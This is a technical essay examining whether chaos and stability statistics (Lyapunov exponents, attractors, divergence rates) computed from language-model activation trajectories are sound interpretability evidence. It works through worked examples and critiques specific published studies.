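# Can chaos and stability statistics on neural activation trajectories be trusted as interpretability evidence?

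## What the statistics measure and what a model's activations look like as a trajectory

A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, the weather, or a formula applied repeatedly to its own output. Physicists and mathematicians describe such systems with several statistics. The Lyapunov exponent gives the rate at which two nearly identical states move apart or together, a fractal dimension measures how much of the available space the system's path fills, and recurrence statistics count how often the path returns to places it has already visited. Researchers now compute the same statistics from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it holds while processing text. These lists change from one stage of the computation to the next, and in order they look like the path of a moving point. Researchers have reported chaos, instability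 and attractors in these paths, and have presented them as findings about how the models compute.

It is an open question whether the statistics support the claims made from them, and the claims sometimes go far beyond the data. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied versions of GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, trained to do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written words. For each of 8,792 school mathematics problems, they recorded six of these vectors, each containing 768 numbers, and used them to compute a quantity they call Lyapunov sensitivity. They concluded that one training method, CODI, produces a stable attractor and another, COCONUT, produces an unstable expanding system. But in mathematics, an attractor is defined by where a system goes in unlimited time from every nearby start,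 and six states fall far short of showing that.

### Chaos in one line of arithmetic

A state is the complete list of numbers that determines what a system does next. A map is a rule that takes the present state to the next one. The map is autonomous if the rule never changes and depends only on the present state. A trajectory, or orbit, is the sequence of states that follows from a given start.

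The standard small example is the logistic map, which takes x to 4x(1−x). Its state is a single number between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.2, the state moves to 0.64, then 0.9216, then 0.2890, and so on. The point 0.75 maps to itself, so it is a fixed point. The numbers 0.3455 and 0.9045 map to each other and form a periodic orbit of length two. *myPhysmatics* (2025) explains that the map has a countable infinity of periodic orbits and a continuum of starting points whose orbits never repeat.

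Take two starts that differ by one millionth, 0.2 and 0.200001, and follow the gap between their orbits:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.000001 | 0.000039 | 0.00091 | 0.0026 | 0.00011 | 0.0068 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

By step 11 the gap is about 2,600 times its original size. At step 12 it shrinks by a factor of 24, because both orbits were close to 0.5 at step 11, where the curve 4x(1−x) is flat and maps neighbouring points to nearly the same value. The gap then grows again until around step 18, when it saturates because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart. After that it only fluctuates and gives no further information about the rate of growth.

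On average, the gap doubles at each step. Poulin and Touchette (2008) explain why in *On a generalization of the logistic map*. If we write x as sin²(πθ), the map becomes "double θ and drop the whole-number part", and doubling θ doubles any small difference in θ. The map's Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, about 0.69 per step, for almost every starting point.

The general definition of the largest Lyapunov exponent, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write it, takes two limits in a fixed order:

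$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\left[\,\lim_{\delta(0)\to 0}\frac{\ln\delta(n)-\ln\delta(0)}{n}\,\right]$$

Here δ(0) is the initial gap and δ(n) is the gap after n steps. The inner limit, in which δ(0) shrinks towards zero, must be taken first so that the gap never saturates, however many steps follow. The table shows what happens otherwise. A gap that starts at one millionth can grow at most a million-fold, and the logarithm of a million is 13.8. The formula therefore returns at most 0.014 after 1,000 steps and almost zero after a million, which makes a chaotic map look neutral. In practice, following the map's derivative instead of a second orbit avoids this problem. For the logistic map, the slope at x is 4(1−2x), and the exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value.

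The time must be long because the distance between orbits grows unevenly. The same pair of orbits gives an average rate of 0.68 over the first 10 steps, 0.39 over the first 12 and 0.70 over the first 18. Averages over a limited number of steps are called finite-time exponents, and they depend on the starting point, the number of steps and how distance is measured. The average settles on a value that describes the system, rather than a particular stretch of orbit, only in the long run.

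In this field, chaos mostly means bounded, non-periodic motion of a deterministic system with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent. Each part of that definition needs its own evidence, because a system can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. The rule "double x" separates any two starting points at an exponential rate of exactly ln 2 per step, but its orbits run off to infinity. The fixed point at 0.75 also has an exponent of ln 2, since the slope there is −2, but a system that starts exactly on it never moves.

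An attractor is a set of states that the dynamics never leave once inside and that draws in all sufficiently near starting states. If the 4 in the logistic map is changed to 2.5, 0.6 becomes an attracting fixed point: the slope there is −0.5, small gaps halve at each step, the exponent is −0.69, and every start strictly between 0 and 1 ends up at 0.6. With the 4 restored, almost every start between 0 and 1 visits every part of that interval, but a start just outside, at 1.001, goes to −0.004 and then toward minus infinity, so the interval is not an attractor by this definition. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, discusses the same map in other coordinates and counts the interval as an attractor under a looser definition, which requires only that a non-negligible share of starts end up in the set and that no smaller closed set draws in the same share. He opens the paper by noting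 that mathematicians had not agreed on the most useful definition. A report of an "attractor" in a language model should therefore include a definition, and both definitions here refer to many starts and unlimited time.

### Three ways to string hidden states together

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector an attention output, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation vector. The model uses the hidden state at the last position, after the last layer,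 to compute probabilities for the next token. It then selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation trajectory is a sequence of such hidden states, and researchers put them in order in three different ways.

A trajectory can follow one token up through the layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the next state equals the present state plus a change. Computers use steps of the same form to approximate the solution of a differential equation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) gives this similarity as the reason for treating the layers as a trajectory, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) traces the idea of treating depth as time to Ruthotto and Haber (2020). In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded activations twice in each of the 32 layers of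 Llama 3.1 8B, which gave them 64 states of 4,096 numbers each. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) used a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per state.

A trajectory can also follow the newest token's hidden state at a single layer as the model writes. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this a horizontal trajectory and the path through the layers a vertical one. The paper uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1,536 numbers per hidden state, with the context window set to 3,096 tokens. Horizontal trajectories are much longer than vertical ones, but they end when the model finishes its answer.

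The remaining kind of trajectory comes from models that feed a vector back into themselves. A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own hidden state; *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) trains such models for an average of 4, 8 or 32 passes. In a latent reasoning step, the model feeds back a hidden vector instead of writing a token. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes COCONUT as using the final hidden state directly as the next input. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) built a similar loop around ordinary released models by feeding back a probability-weighted average of token vectors after a fixed prompt, and could run it for as many steps as computing resources allowed.

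| Order of the states | Model | Number of states | Numbers per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, one token | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 4,096 |
| Layers, one token | Qwen2-14B | 40 | 5,120 |
| Generated tokens, one layer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | up to about 3,000 | 1,536 |
| Latent reasoning steps | GPT-2 small with CODI or COCONUT | 6 | 768 |
| Feedback loop with a fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-0.5B | up to 100,000 | 896 |

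The logistic map has one coordinate and can be run for any number of steps. Apart from the feedback loop, the model data mostly have many coordinates and few steps. Sixty-four points leave almost all of a 4,096-dimensional space unvisited, and any six points fit inside a flat five-dimensional slice of it.

### What researchers want from the numbers, and what they claim

These statistics are appealing because they describe a network as a whole. Most work on the inner mechanisms of language models instead looks for circuits, small groups of components that carry out an identifiable job. Fernando and Guitchounts complain that this has yielded only fragmentary insights. They point to neuroscience, where researchers learned a good deal about movement by treating the activity of a whole population of neurons as one moving state. In some of that work, before a movement begins, the population settles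 into a preparatory state that resists noise. Jaca and colleagues present their diagnostics as a complement to circuit analysis, measuring stability, divergence and attractor structure across the network, and they hope the diagnostics will help with practical matters such as reproducibility. With a sound measure of stability, an engineer might be able to tell whether a rounding error at the first token will have changed the answer by the five-hundredth, which can't be learned from a circuit diagram of one component.

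Published studies make very different claims based on these statistics, often within one paper. The most modest claim is that a statistic differs between conditions. For example, Duraipandian and colleagues find that their sensitivity measure jumps above zero at one step in COCONUT and stays below zero throughout in CODI. Such a claim can be true and useful whatever the statistic measures. Supporting it requires a fair comparison and enough examples, but no dynamical systems theory.

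Saying that the model is chaotic or has an attractor is a bigger step, because the number must then mean what it means in the theory. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, point out that anyone can compute the mean of data that fall into two separate clumps, but the result describes hardly any of the data. Algorithms for Lyapunov exponents also return a value for sequences that don't come from a suitable system. For example, Li and colleagues found that hidden states in their model grow in size by about 8 percent per layer through most of the network. If two vectors both grow by 8 percent, so does the distance between them, and a naive calculation gives a positive "exponent" of 0.08 per layer even though nothing unstable has happened.

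Claims about attractors have a similar problem. One mathematical argument about COCONUT rests on the assumption that its latent states converge to a fixed point or enter an attracting set. In support, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows six latent states drawing closer together in a two-dimensional projection that preserves 99 percent of their variance. That percentage is good evidence that the projection is faithful, but it doesn't show what later states would do or whether other starting points would lead to the same place.

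The strongest claim is that the dynamics explain how the model reasons. Li and colleagues write that reasoning ability "stems from a chaotic process" of extracting information from the model's parameters. Duraipandian and colleagues infer different "cognitive mechanisms" from the shapes of their plots, with COCONUT keeping many lines of reasoning open and CODI sorting problems into two modes. Even a perfectly measured exponent would not establish this kind of claim, because a system can be chaotic without the chaos contributing to its reasoning. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, small changes to the initial values had a substantial effect on the model's reasoning. But disturbing activations in the wrong place will disrupt any computation that runs on them, whether or not it is chaotic.

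## Whether an activation sequence has a Lyapunov exponent at all

Some systems have no Lyapunov exponent because the average growth rate of small gaps between their trajectories never converges. For example, a system might double these gaps for 1 step, halve them for the next 10, double them for the next 100, and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as the one before. At the ends of successive stretches, the average rate since the start alternates between about +0.57 and −0.57 per step, however long the system runs.

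### The conditions for an exponent

In 1968 Valery Oseledets proved a theorem that gives conditions under which the long-run rates exist. Its basic form applies to one map acting repeatedly on the complete state of a system. It also requires an invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over states such that if we draw a state from it and apply the map, the new state follows the same distribution. A continuous map whose states stay inside a closed, bounded region has at least one. If the map's derivatives are also not too extreme on average, then for almost every starting state in that distribution, every small displacement has a definite long-run rate of growth or shrinkage. There are at most as many different rates as there are coordinates, and the highest is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the distribution doesn't split into parts that the map keeps separate, almost all starting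 states share the same rates.

The logistic map from the previous section meets these conditions. Its long orbits spend much of their time near 0 and 1, and the fraction of time they spend in each region is fixed. The average logarithm of the absolute slope, weighted by those fractions, is ln 2.

The state has to be complete, meaning that two systems in the same state must have the same future. A pendulum's angle alone is not a complete state, because two pendulums at the same angle can be swinging in opposite directions. The gap between their angles then immediately grows from zero, so the ratio of the later gap to the earlier one is infinite even though their motion isn't chaotic.

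The theorem also covers maps that change from step to step, provided the statistics of those changes stay the same over time, as when a fixed random process supplies the maps. This matters for recurrent neural networks, an older design that updates a fixed-size state with the same weights at every step, because each new input changes the map. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and Puelma Touzel, 2020) uses the exponents for this kind of input-driven system.

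### Layers, tokens and loops

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a trajectory through the layers follows a different rule at every step, and it ends after a few dozen steps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) state in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the limit that defines a Lyapunov exponent does not exist for transformers, because they have finitely many layers. Jaca and colleagues also call the layer-by-layer map non-autonomous, meaning that its rule changes from step to step. Li and colleagues call their own measure a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" because the layers differ and the depth is finite.

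Even a large number of layers doesn't approximate the infinite limit that defines a Lyapunov exponent, unless something determines what the further layers would be. Suppose we extend a 40-layer model with infinitely many layers. The exponent is ln 2 if each added layer doubles the distance between any two activations, and −ln 2 if each halves it. The original 40 layers don't affect either value, so we can't determine which is right by measuring them.

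Trajectories across generated tokens are better on this point, since the model uses the same weights for every token. But the newest token's hidden state is only part of the complete state, because the model also reads stored attention data from all earlier tokens to produce the next one, and this data grows with every step. Jaca and colleagues define the state as the hidden states of the whole context window but follow only the newest token's vector. Two texts can have almost the same newest vector and very different histories, so they can diverge for the same reason the two pendulums do.

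Written tokens cause a further difficulty, because an exponent is defined from an infinitely small gap and text can't change by an infinitely small amount. Li and colleagues recognize this problem and try to avoid it by representing the text as a list of embedding vectors, which stand for tokens at the model's input. They then define an exponent as the growth of a vanishingly small change to the initial vectors after m rounds of generation. If the model always picks its most probable token, then, barring exact ties, a small enough change to the prompt's vectors leaves all m choices the same. The original and changed lists still differ by exactly the initial change, so the exponent is zero for every model and nearly every prompt.

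Looped models come closest to meeting the conditions. With a fixed prompt, the rule and the set of vectors it acts on stay the same, and a researcher can run the model for thousands of passes to check whether the motion stays bounded. The complete state then consists of the vectors at all positions that the block updates. COCONUT's latent reasoning steps meet the conditions less easily, because the state grows as each new vector joins the context that later steps read.

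### Changing the units changes the rate

A finite stack of layers has another problem, which is that its growth rate depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we multiply every hidden state after layer n by cⁿ, where c is some positive number. Every gap after layer n grows by the same factor, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{c^{n}\,\delta(n)}{\delta(0)} \;=\; \ln c \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{\delta(n)}{\delta(0)}$$

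The rescaling adds ln c to the rate. Setting c = 1.1 adds 0.095 per layer, and we can get any rate by choosing c.

The exponent of a repeated map can't be changed this way, because changing units at every step would turn the one map into a sequence of different maps. A single change of units, kept throughout, stretches or shrinks gaps by at most a constant factor, and the logarithm of a constant divided by n goes to zero as n grows. A true exponent is therefore the same whether we measure the state in metres or feet. Layers don't repeat a single map, so nothing rules out changing units between them.

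The rescaled network could be built in practice. In models like Llama and Qwen, each block rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, and the model does the same before computing its output. An engineer could therefore multiply the running sum by c at every layer and scale up each block's contribution to match. The resulting network would give the same probabilities for every text but have a different "exponent".

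Trained models have a rescaling of this kind built in. Li and colleagues found that hidden states grow by about 8 percent per layer, which raises the logarithm of their length by 0.075 per layer. The rise is steeper up to layer 9, at 0.27 per layer, and by layer 38 the vectors are about ninety times longer. Suppose the logarithm of the gap between two states grows by 0.05 per layer in the later layers. The states then separate in raw units, but the logarithm of the gap as a share of the vectors' length falls by 0.025 per layer, and this share is closer to what the next block responds to. In the last layer, where the vectors get shorter, the angle between two states can widen while the raw gap shrinks.

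This growth is common. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, traced tokens through 38 openly available models. For each token they measured how far the hidden state moves from one layer to the next, and computed

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\text{length of step } t}{\text{length of the first step}}$$

Over 1,200 benchmark prompts, this rate stayed fairly constant across the depth of most trained models, whereas activations in untrained models moved in nearly equal steps. The formula looks just like the one for a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, but it uses a single trajectory, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring trajectories separate.

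### The norm of one Jacobian is not an exponent

Many studies avoid comparing two trajectories by computing a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in a step's input changes its output. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. It is tempting to take the logarithm of a Jacobian's norm as the exponent. A two-by-two example shows what goes wrong:

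$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of A is about 5.05, with logarithm 1.62, so a single step can stretch a displacement about fivefold, but this expansion is temporary. Applying A repeatedly to the displacement (0, 1) gives (5, 0.5), then (5, 0.25), then (3.75, 0.125), after which the displacement shrinks toward zero. The second coordinate adds to the first at each step, but it also halves each time, so its contribution soon becomes negligible. The table gives the largest possible stretch after n steps and the corresponding rate per step.

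| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stretch | 5.05 | 5.01 | 3.75 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.098 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 |
| Rate per step | 1.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.54 | −0.68 |

The long-run exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69. Averaging the logarithms of the one-step norms would give 1.62 for any number of steps, because the average doesn't account for whether each step stretches the same direction as the step before it. Even after 40 steps, about the depth of a language model, the correct finite-time rate still differs noticeably from −0.69.

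Matrices like A are called non-normal because they lack a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Eigenvectors are the directions that a matrix only lengthens or shortens, and A has just one. The factor by which a matrix scales an eigenvector is its eigenvalue, and the size of the largest eigenvalue is the spectral radius. For A, the spectral radius is 0.5, and its logarithm is the correct exponent. This works only because the same matrix acts at every step. If we alternate A with its mirror image, which has the 5 in the bottom left corner, both matrices still have a spectral radius of 0.5, but each stretches the direction that the other has just produced. Gaps grow by a factor of 5.05 at every step, and the exponent is +1.62. In a stack of differing layers, then, neither the norms nor the eigenvalues of the individual Jacobians determine the overall growth, so one has to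 multiply the Jacobians together along an actual trajectory.

### What the layer-wise studies measured

Li and colleagues tested their quasi-exponent on Qwen2-14B with the input "Cats are animals". They changed a single coordinate of one token's hidden state by 0.01, or a different coordinate by 1 percent of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. For each coordinate of the following layer's output, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its change to the original change. They called a coordinate divergent if the result was positive and convergent otherwise. Shallow layers mostly showed convergence and deeper layers showed pronounced divergence, so they inferred that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions.

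The convergent labels are weak evidence of contraction. Suppose a layer preserves the total length of a disturbance and spreads it evenly over 5,120 coordinates. Each coordinate then changes by about 1/72 of the disturbance's original length and scores −4.3, so every coordinate looks convergent although the disturbance has not shrunk. Divergent coordinates are better evidence of growth, since the whole vector changes at least as much as any one coordinate. But they show growth over only a single step, which the matrix A also produces.

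In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest activations in every layer to zero and tested the model on 11,528 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese benchmark. Zeroing the smallest 5 percent cut accuracy by more than 20 percent. This is a sign of fragility, but the experiment introduces a new change at every layer. Sensitivity to initial conditions concerns whether a single small change at the start grows or shrinks as the system runs without further interference.

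*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) is much more thorough, and it doesn't claim to find chaos. Fernando and Guitchounts computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. For OLMo, they did this before training, after 471,000 steps and after 1.41 million steps. They also multiplied the layers' Jacobians and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a disturbance survives to the last layer. In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers combined, out of 4,096 directions. In OLMo, the effective rank for all layers combined falls during training from about 326 to 42, or to 55.5 according to another table in the paper.

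They then split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and its non-normal part, which corresponds to the 5 in the matrix A. They kept the eigenvalues fixed and scaled the non-normal part up or down. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Restoring the non-normal part raised the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude. So in trained models, as in the small example, the eigenvalues of the separate layers leave out much of what happens to a disturbance as it passes through the network.

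These numbers may not apply to a model that is reading a text, for two reasons. First, Fernando and Guitchounts gave each block one token's vector with no context, so attention could not use any other tokens. Second, they ran the experiment on Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples. Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in the average, and that its stretching factors can differ grossly from theirs.

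Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, apply the idea to steps of written reasoning instead of layers. They argue that errors grow exponentially along a chain of reasoning, so a positive exponent λ limits its useful length. However, the paper defines λ in several ways. In the main argument, λ is the logarithm of the spectral radius of I + J, where J is the Jacobian of a step's update and the identity matrix I represents the part of the state that carries over. The appendix first uses the logarithm of the largest norm of I + J, then the logarithm of the norm of J alone. For a step that changes nothing, J is zero, so the exponent is 0 by the first two definitions and minus infinity by the last.

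The working system uses none of them, because computing Jacobians would be too expensive. It estimates λ from attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens:

$$\hat\lambda = -2.5 + 0.85 \times \text{mean attention entropy}$$

To find the two constants, the researchers took 100 mathematics problems and marked by hand the first step at which the model's logic failed. They labelled all earlier steps stable and all later ones unstable, then fitted a logistic regression to the entropy values to separate the two classes. A positive λ̂ therefore means that the entropy resembles the entropy after a reasoning failure. Although λ̂ is called an exponent, it is a failure detector, and the paper reports no comparison of its values with growth rates from actual Jacobians.

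Text length may also account for part of the fit. The estimate turns positive at an entropy of 2.94. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, this equals the entropy of attention spread evenly over 19 tokens. The highest possible entropy rises as the text gets longer, and the steps labelled unstable always come later than the stable ones in the same problem.

The detector can still be useful. When the running total of λ̂ passes a threshold, the system has the model summarize its verified progress and start again from the summary. On a set of olympiad-level problems, this raised the success rate of LLaMA-3-70B from 12.5 to 42.7 percent and that of LLaMA-3.1-70B from 76.8 to 83.4 percent, in separate comparisons. But the gain hardly depends on where λ̂ changes sign. A test with a smaller model varied the multiplier, fitted at 0.85, from 0.5 to 1.2. If the constant stayed at −2.5, this moves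 the supposed boundary of chaos from an entropy of 5.0 down to 2.1. At the preferred threshold, the success rate was 53.1 percent at one extreme and 54.8 percent at the other, compared with 56.8 percent for the fitted value and 49.3 percent for a rival method.

### Finite-depth rates as measures of sensitivity

Even if all these objections are correct, a growth rate over finitely many layers is still useful. It measures how much a small change at one point in the network alters the values at a later point, which requires no infinite limit. Only the units at the two ends affect the result, because any rescaling of the layers in between cancels when the Jacobians are multiplied together. A researcher can choose ends with meaningful units, such as pixel values and output probabilities.

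In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to sort points in a plane into two classes and computed the largest finite-time exponent at each point. In narrow, deep networks, high values formed ridges along the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the input can change the predicted class. They also tested a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each on images of handwritten digits. Images with larger exponents had higher error rates and less certain predictions from a group of ten separately trained networks. This link to errors gives the exponent a meaning that doesn't depend on chaos. The ridges faded as the networks were made wider, however, so the method may be less informative for very wide models.

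Ostrow and colleagues use finite-time rates in language models to explain the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates hidden states into words using an averaged Jacobian. Their theory implies that the lens favours directions along which disturbances grow through the remaining layers, stay steady from token to token, and behave similarly across texts. On held-out text in four open models, the lens's leading directions scored highest on all three properties, and scores fell steadily for lower-ranked directions.

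Depth also has a true exponent, in theory, for random networks with an unlimited supply of layers drawn from one fixed distribution. The rule still changes from layer to layer, but the statistics of those changes stay the same, which is the looser form of Oseledets' condition. Furstenberg and Kesten proved the result for products of random matrices in the 1960s. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) extends it to networks with Leaky ReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a constant. The paper proves that the logarithm of the activation vector's length, divided by the number of layers, converges to a fixed number for almost every random choice of weights. With two neurons per layer, a constant of 0.1 and a standard way of choosing the initial weights, that number is about −0.82, so signals die out quickly.

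Their exponent describes the length of one activation vector. In these networks, making the input 1 percent longer makes every later vector 1 percent longer, so the exponent also gives the growth of a disturbance that points along the vector. It doesn't measure how fast two inputs pointing in different directions separate. Kogler and colleagues show that the result fails for ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and for weights that are all positive. At finite depth, the measured rate varies randomly around its limit by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of layers, so halving the error requires four times as many layers.

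Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, do measure separation. They built random networks 500 neurons wide and 20 layers deep, choosing Tanh or Swish at random as each neuron's activation function. They added a small disturbance at right angles to the state, recorded how much each layer stretched it, and rescaled it to its original size before the next layer so that it never saturated. To get the exponent, they discarded the first five layers and averaged the logarithms of the remaining stretch factors. The exponent was negative when most neurons used Tanh, positive when nearly all used Swish, and crossed zero at about 83 percent Swish. Near that transition, a network with too few layers looks neutral whether its true exponent is positive or negative, and halving the distance from the transition doubles the number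 of layers needed to tell which it is.

A trained language model falls outside this theory because its layers are not independent draws from a distribution, and nothing specifies what layer 41 of a 40-layer model would be. OLMo's Jacobians also change during training, which shows how far a model moves from its random start. One could train models with 20, 40, 80 and 160 layers by the same recipe and test whether their rates, in units fixed beforehand, approach a common value. If they did, that limit would be an exponent of the recipe, and each model's rate would be a finite-depth estimate of it.

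## Divergence rates estimated from recorded sequences

Researchers obtained the growth rates in the previous section by computing the network's derivatives or by changing an activation and measuring the effect. Often, they have only a recording, a list of states in order, with no second run from a slightly different start. Physicists had the same problem in the 1980s with data from fluids and chemical reactions. They searched one long recording for two moments when the system was in almost the same state, and treated what followed each moment as a separate run. The rate at which the two runs move apart estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent.

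### Following one pair at a time

Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985), in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, published the first algorithm of this kind for exponents that are zero or positive. Their recordings contained a single measured quantity, such as the concentration of bromide in a reacting mixture, so they first had to build states from it. A delay embedding does this by grouping each measurement with several later ones at fixed intervals. If the system is deterministic and the groups are large enough, the resulting vectors trace out a faithful copy of its attractor. The algorithm then works as follows:

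1. Take the first state as the reference and find its nearest neighbour elsewhere in the recording, at least one typical cycle away in time.
2. Follow both states forward for a while and take the logarithm of the final distance divided by the initial distance.
3. Replace the neighbour with another recorded state that is close to the reference's new position and lies in nearly the same direction from it.
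4. Repeat to the end of the recording, add up the logarithms and divide by the total time.

The replacements keep the gap small, as the definition of an exponent requires. A gap gradually turns toward the direction of fastest growth, but a new neighbour in a different direction undoes some of that turning and makes the estimate too low. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, turning the gap by about 19 degrees at each replacement lowers the estimated exponent by 10 percent if the algorithm follows each pair for one orbit.

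Following a pair of states for too long also lowers the estimated divergence rate, because the motion of a bounded chaotic system has to fold back on itself, which brings separated states together again. An embedding with too few coordinates raises the estimate. For example, states on the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor can coincide in a two-dimensional reconstruction. These false neighbours separate almost at once and add a large positive term to the sum.

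The algorithm did well on computer-generated series with known exponents. Wolf and colleagues estimated the exponent of the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map, to within 5 percent from only 128 points. They used 65,536 points to come within 10 percent for an equation whose attractor has a dimension of about 3.6. The number of points needed rises steeply with dimension, which matters a great deal for hidden states.

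### Averaging over many pairs

Wolf's algorithm returns a number whether or not the distance between neighbouring states grows exponentially. Rosenstein, Collins and De Luca (1993), in *A practical method for calculating largest Lyapunov exponents from small data sets*, and Holger Kantz (1994) introduced methods that show whether the growth is exponential. Both methods follow the neighbours of many reference states forward without replacing them, then plot the average logarithm of the distance against time. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

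Rosenstein's method follows only the nearest neighbour of each reference state. Kantz's method follows every neighbour within a chosen distance ε. Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, give its formula as

$$S(\varepsilon,t)=\left\langle \ln\left(\frac{1}{|U_n|}\sum_{n'\in U_n}|s_{n+t}-s_{n'+t}|\right)\right\rangle_n$$

Here Uₙ is the set of neighbours of state n, |Uₙ| is their number, and s is the measured quantity. The angle brackets denote an average over reference states. A slope counts as an exponent only if it stays the same over a range of ε and for all sufficiently large embedding dimensions. On data from a carbon dioxide laser, the curve had a clear straight part with a slope of 0.38 per cycle, and a separately fitted model of the laser gave 0.35. On recordings of human breathing, the curve had no straight part, and Hegger and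 colleagues did not estimate an exponent from it.

One choice that affects the slope is how far apart in time two states must be to count as neighbours. Successive states of a smoothly moving system are close together simply because little time has passed. They follow each other along the same path, so the distance between them shows no lasting growth, and including such pairs pulls the slope toward zero. The usual remedy is a Theiler window, which excludes all pairs less than w steps apart. For the laser, Hegger and colleagues set w to 1,000 samples, or about 19 cycles. A token's path through a transformer's layers also needs a window, because each layer only adds to the previous state, but even a ten-step window would use up much of a 40-layer recording.

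The estimated slope also depends on the neighbourhood size, ε. If ε is large, the pairs start far apart and soon reach the width of the attractor, so the curve flattens early and the slope is too low. If ε is very small, few pairs qualify and noise dominates their distances. Among 1,000 values from the logistic map, a typical nearest neighbour is about 0.0002 away, while two random values are typically about 0.25 apart. The gap can therefore grow about a thousandfold, which takes about ten steps at ln 2 per step.

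The estimated rate also depends on whether logarithms are taken before or after averaging. Suppose a system stretches the distance between nearby trajectories fourfold in half of its states and leaves it unchanged in the other half. The average logarithm of the stretch is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the correct exponent if the system visits both halves equally. The logarithm of the average stretch is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Averaging distances over the whole recording before taking the logarithm biases the rate upward because the fastest-growing pairs dominate the average. Kantz's formula reduces this bias by averaging distances only among neighbours of the same state, which all undergo nearly the same stretching, and then averaging the logarithms across states.

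Finally, the analyst has to choose where the straight part of the curve begins and ends. Including the flat part at the end lowers the slope. Including the first few steps often raises it, because the curve can rise steeply for a short time while the gaps turn toward the fastest-growing direction. The matrix A in the previous section produces such temporary growth without any long-run growth. Bradley and Kantz consider dimension estimates fairly robust but call Lyapunov exponent estimates unstable, because they are often extremely sensitive to such settings, to noise and to the length of the data. They recommend repeating any analysis with different settings and on each half of the recording separately.

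### Why noise produces positive exponents

All three methods can return a positive exponent for random data, even though no rule carries one state to the next. The methods select each state's nearest neighbour, so the pair starts unusually close together. In random data nothing keeps the pair close at the next step, so the distance returns to its typical value, and the algorithm records the increase as growth.

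The effect is easy to calculate for a recording the size of GPT-2 small's hidden states. Take 1,000 independent random vectors with 768 coordinates, each coordinate drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The difference between two vectors has variance 2 in every coordinate, so its typical length is √(2 × 768), or about 39.2. Distances from any one vector to the others vary by only about 0.9 around this value. The smallest of 999 such distances lies a little over three standard deviations below the average, at about 36.4. One step later, the pair is again about 39.2 apart, and the logarithm of the distance has risen by

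$$\ln\frac{39.2}{36.4}\approx 0.07$$

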